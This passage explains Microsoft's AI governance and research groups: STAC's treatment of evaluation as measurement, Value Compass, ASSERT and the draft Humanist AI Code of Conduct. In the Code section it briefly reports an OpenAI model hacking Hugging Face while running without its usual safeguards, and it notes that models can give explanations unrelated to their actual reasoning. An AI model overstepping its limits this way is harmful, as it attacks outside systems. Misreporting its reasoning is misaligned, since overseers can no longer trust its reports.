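Some of the program's research concerns public laws. A Renmin University project by Rui Guo and Haijun Jin aims to improve legal compliance "through effective communication", according to Microsoft Research. Two other legal scholars, Ryan Whalen of the University of Hong Kong and Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie University, are fellows working on copyright protection for users' data. These projects are closer to compliance than Value Compass is, but they don't concern compliance with Microsoft's Standard.

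Microsoft's governance also involves a lot of measurement. Its AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. The benchmarks on Microsoft's internal testing platform cover both abilities, such as biology research, and risks, such as hazardous content. In 2026 Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests. A team could presumably use it to check whether a family chatbot presents both sides of a dispute.

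The techniques therefore differ less than the purposes. Value Compass and ASSERT both turn an abstract idea into test questions and score a model's answers. But a team using ASSERT starts with a description of good behavior, so a bad result is a reason to fix the product. Schwartz's theory doesn't include a correct amount of tradition or self-direction, so a company that wanted to use a value profile in a release decision would first have to decide how much of each is correct.

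## Who else at Microsoft studies AI and society or sets its models' values?

Several groups at Microsoft work on questions close to those of Societal AI. The most similar is the Sociotechnical Alignment Center in New York, which also uses social science to evaluate AI. Its effect on Microsoft's products is much better documented than Societal AI's. Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own models, is responsible for their values and published a draft code of conduct for them in September 2026.

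### FATE and the Sociotechnical Alignment Center

FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI) is a research group in Microsoft's North American labs. Its researchers, who come from computer science and the social sciences, study whether AI systems treat people fairly, who should answer for the harm they do, and how well people can understand them. In November 2025, Hanna Wallach (2025), a vice president at Microsoft Research, advertised an internship and a postdoctoral position in the group. Such jobs usually start the following year, so FATE almost certainly continued into 2026.

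Wallach founded the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) in 2022, the year of the first Societal AI workshop. STAC's researchers measure the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems. Microsoft Research's group page, *STAC* (2024, last revised January 2026), mentions extensive work with FATE and lists ten members, at least six of them applied scientists. It also lists four collaborators, including Sarah Bird, who has led responsible AI work on Microsoft's products.

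The page describes STAC as part of the "research pillar" of Microsoft's responsible AI investments, which fits the company's use of STAC's research in its automated evaluations. The evidence for that use comes from Microsoft itself and concerns its tests, not the text of the Standard. Microsoft hasn't publicly described any such use of Societal AI's work. FATE's influence is harder to trace, but some of it probably comes through STAC, since FATE researchers such as Solon Barocas and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan helped write STAC's main statement of its approach.

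### Evaluation as a measurement problem

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), including coauthors at the University of Michigan and Stanford, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. Nobody can directly observe how much an AI system stereotypes people or how democratic a country is, and people disagree about what "stereotype" and "democratic" mean. Scoring either one therefore involves a series of choices, which the researchers want evaluators to make openly.

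They adapt a framework by two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels, which the paper illustrates with text that demeans social groups:

1. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition. The evaluators choose the groups to cover, such as women or people with disabilities. They then search fields like sociolinguistics for patterns that make a text demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an "indicator", which is a count of how often it occurs in an answer.
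3. The *measurement instruments* are the procedures for getting the counts. The evaluators might train people to mark the patterns, using written guidelines with examples and counterexamples.
4. The *measurements* are the scores. If an answer compares women to objects twice and people with disabilities to a disease once, it scores 2 + 1 = 3. The score for a set of answers is the sum of their scores.

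Even this simple sum involves a judgment, because it treats every pattern as equally bad. The result also depends on which answers the evaluators collect. A chatbot's answers to programming questions would contain hardly any demeaning text, even if its answers about disability contained a lot.

The researchers emphasize most the separation of the second level from the third. People with disabilities could read the definition and object that it leaves out a pattern they find demeaning, such as calling them "inspirational", without having to understand the software that does the counting. If there were no written definition, they would have to work out the evaluators' assumptions from the instrument.

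According to Wallach and her coauthors, AI researchers often don't define the concept they're measuring. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, define stereotypes only in general terms. Their makers relied on crowdworkers, who had to interpret the term themselves and could disagree about, for example, whether a true generalization counts. It's therefore hard to know what a model's score on either benchmark means.

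Once there are scores, the evaluators have to check whether they are valid. The paper describes seven kinds of evidence, all of which bear on construct validity:

| Kind of validity | What to check in the example |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and method look reasonable to a colleague, or do they miss common slurs? |
| Content | Does the definition cover the most important parts of the concept, and do the instruments match it? |
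| Convergent | Are the scores similar to those from a trusted measure of the same thing or something close to it? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of text that is merely hostile or negative? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what people already know, such as that demeaning text often causes complaints? |
| Predictive | Can the scores predict something related, such as whether the user's request mentioned one of the groups? |
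| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? Would a filter stop members of a group from writing about their own lives? |

The paper makes a stronger case for the problem than for the solution. It cites earlier research that found AI systems' scores on mathematical reasoning correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which shouldn't matter if the tests measured reasoning alone. But it's a position paper and reports no experiment showing that evaluators who follow the four levels get better results than those who don't. The researchers also concede that there is no definitive answer to how valid a measurement must be, and that better measurements won't inevitably lead to better AI systems.

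### How this differs from borrowing human tests

Wallach and her coauthors use the social scientists' process but not their tests. They warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people, such as competency exams. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also read a contract, because people tend to learn the two skills together. But a language model might pass after seeing thousands of similar questions in training and still misread a contract.

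For this warning, the STAC researchers cite a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on evaluating AI with psychometrics. The description fits *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, which Xing Xie wrote with several others, including Fang Luo and Luning Sun, two of the Societal AI program's outside partners. If it is the same paper, the STAC researchers knew the program's work and agreed with an important part of it. That would mean the two groups are closer in their thinking than Microsoft's governance reports suggest, although a citation doesn't show that they have worked together.

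The Value Compass team and STAC still differ in where they get their definitions. The Value Compass team uses Schwartz's list of values, which psychologists developed by studying people. Under STAC's framework, the team would first have to explain what it means for a language model to hold one of those values.

Valuing tradition could mean praising customs and family duty, or it could mean recommending the customary choice when both choices are reasonable. The invented chatbot advises a woman whose father wants her to come home and run the family shop. If it warmly praised family duty in every answer but told her to keep her job, it would score high on the first definition and low on the second. Value Compass scores the values that an answer expresses, so it could well count the praise, but the woman would probably care more about the advice.

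### Applied projects and tools for crises

Two other groups with "societal" in their names do different work. SCAI, the Center for Societal impact through Cloud and Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Research India, supports projects that apply technology to social problems. The Societal Resilience team at Microsoft Research builds open tools for crises. For example, Microsoft researchers worked with the International Organization for Migration to develop a way to publish artificial records that preserve the statistics on human trafficking without exposing real victims.

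Both groups mainly use AI as a means to other goals. A SCAI team would ask whether a farming chatbot improves people's harvests, while a Societal AI researcher would ask whose values its advice reflects. It's uncertain whether SCAI and the Societal Resilience team still operate under those names in 2026, and whether the Office of Responsible AI has ever used their work.

Microsoft continues to do work of this kind. In its 2026 report, the company describes designing AI with communities in East Africa and South Asia, and a public ranking of speech recognition systems that covers 39 African languages. It also describes research on evaluating AI across languages and cultures, with six locales represented in a working group of the industry consortium MLCommons. This is close to Societal AI's interest in culture, but a system can work equally well in Swahili and English and still give every user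 advice that reflects one culture's values. Microsoft Research is also studying which design choices help people keep their agency and rely on AI only as much as they should. That overlaps with the program's questions about human thinking and collaboration, but the summary of this work doesn't name the team behind it.

### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI has been free to build powerful general-purpose models only since 2025, when Microsoft and OpenAI dropped contract terms that had prevented it, according to *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal. On September 14, 2026, the division published the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, about 15,000 words on how its MAI models should behave.

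The Code starts from the premise that people matter more than AI. Reece (2026), a software developer who quoted its opening on his blog, read it as rejecting the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. The Code also opposes rights or legal personhood for AI. Microsoft AI says it will give up some generality, autonomy or capability if that is necessary to make a system useful and safe.

Most of the specific rules protect human control. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, and the Bloomberg report describe rules under which a model must

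- refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, whatever its users or the businesses that deploy it want;
- accept correction and shutdown by authorized people, and never deceive users or evade oversight;
- stay within the task it was given, and hold any AI agents it delegates to under limits at least as strict;
- leave a task unfinished if finishing it would break the Code.

The last rule responds to incidents like the one in which an OpenAI model, running without its usual safeguards, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Code also sets a chain of command, in which its rules rank above a user's preferences and nothing on a web page can change those rules. Models must also keep their reasoning visible. Compliance with that requirement is hard to verify, because a model can produce a tidy explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

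Microsoft wasn't yet using the Code in training when the draft came out, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). Microsoft AI opened a six-week public consultation, which would have ended in late October, and promised a revised version toward the end of 2026. It plans to use that version to guide model development from 2027. As of early December, the revision doesn't seem to have appeared. It's also unclear how Microsoft AI will train models to follow the Code, which matters because a model can recite a rule and still break it.

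According to Bloomberg, Microsoft AI drafted the Code in consultation with business leaders and experts in law, ethics and philosophy. Societal AI's partners come from some of the same fields, but Bloomberg doesn't name the experts. Neither Bloomberg nor Gibson mentions Societal AI, Value Compass, the Office or the Standard. This is only weak evidence that the Code doesn't cite them, because a short news story would probably leave out such references.

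The Standard applies to Microsoft AI's models, and Microsoft uses the division's image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, as a case study in its responsible AI reporting. The Standard sets out what employees must do before a release, whereas the Code describes how the model should act. The Code's prohibitions on anthropomorphizing AI, which Bloomberg thinks go further than OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, have a similar aim to the Standard's Sensitive Interactions Policy. The similarity may be due to collaboration, or just to a shared worry about users who become attached to chatbots.

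### One code and many cultures

The Code gives every MAI model the same basic values, while the Societal AI researchers start from the fact that people's values differ. The two approaches are partly compatible. A rule against helping to build biological weapons doesn't need to vary by country, and a model would be dangerous anywhere if its users could vote on whether it could be shut down.

The Code's more general aims are harder to apply. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that the industry doesn't agree enough that "the purpose of technology is to serve humanity". That purpose doesn't settle what a model should do when people want different things. The woman with the job in another city and the father with the family shop both matter more than the chatbot, but the published accounts of the Code give no rule for choosing between them. A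 business that deploys the model could tell it to present both sides, which would fit the chain of command. Without that instruction, the answer will depend on the preferences the model picked up in training.

At the 2022 workshop, Pascale Fung objected to letting engineers choose a system's values. Microsoft AI partly addresses this by involving outside experts and consulting the public, but it still decides which comments to accept. The people who answer a technology company's consultation are also unlikely to be typical of the billions who might use its models.

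Microsoft AI could use Value Compass to measure a model before and after training it on the Code, and see whether its scores moved closer to some countries' values and away from others'. The conformity scores would be especially interesting, because a model that has learned to accept correction from authorized people might also start advising its users to defer to their bosses or parents, which Microsoft AI may not have intended.
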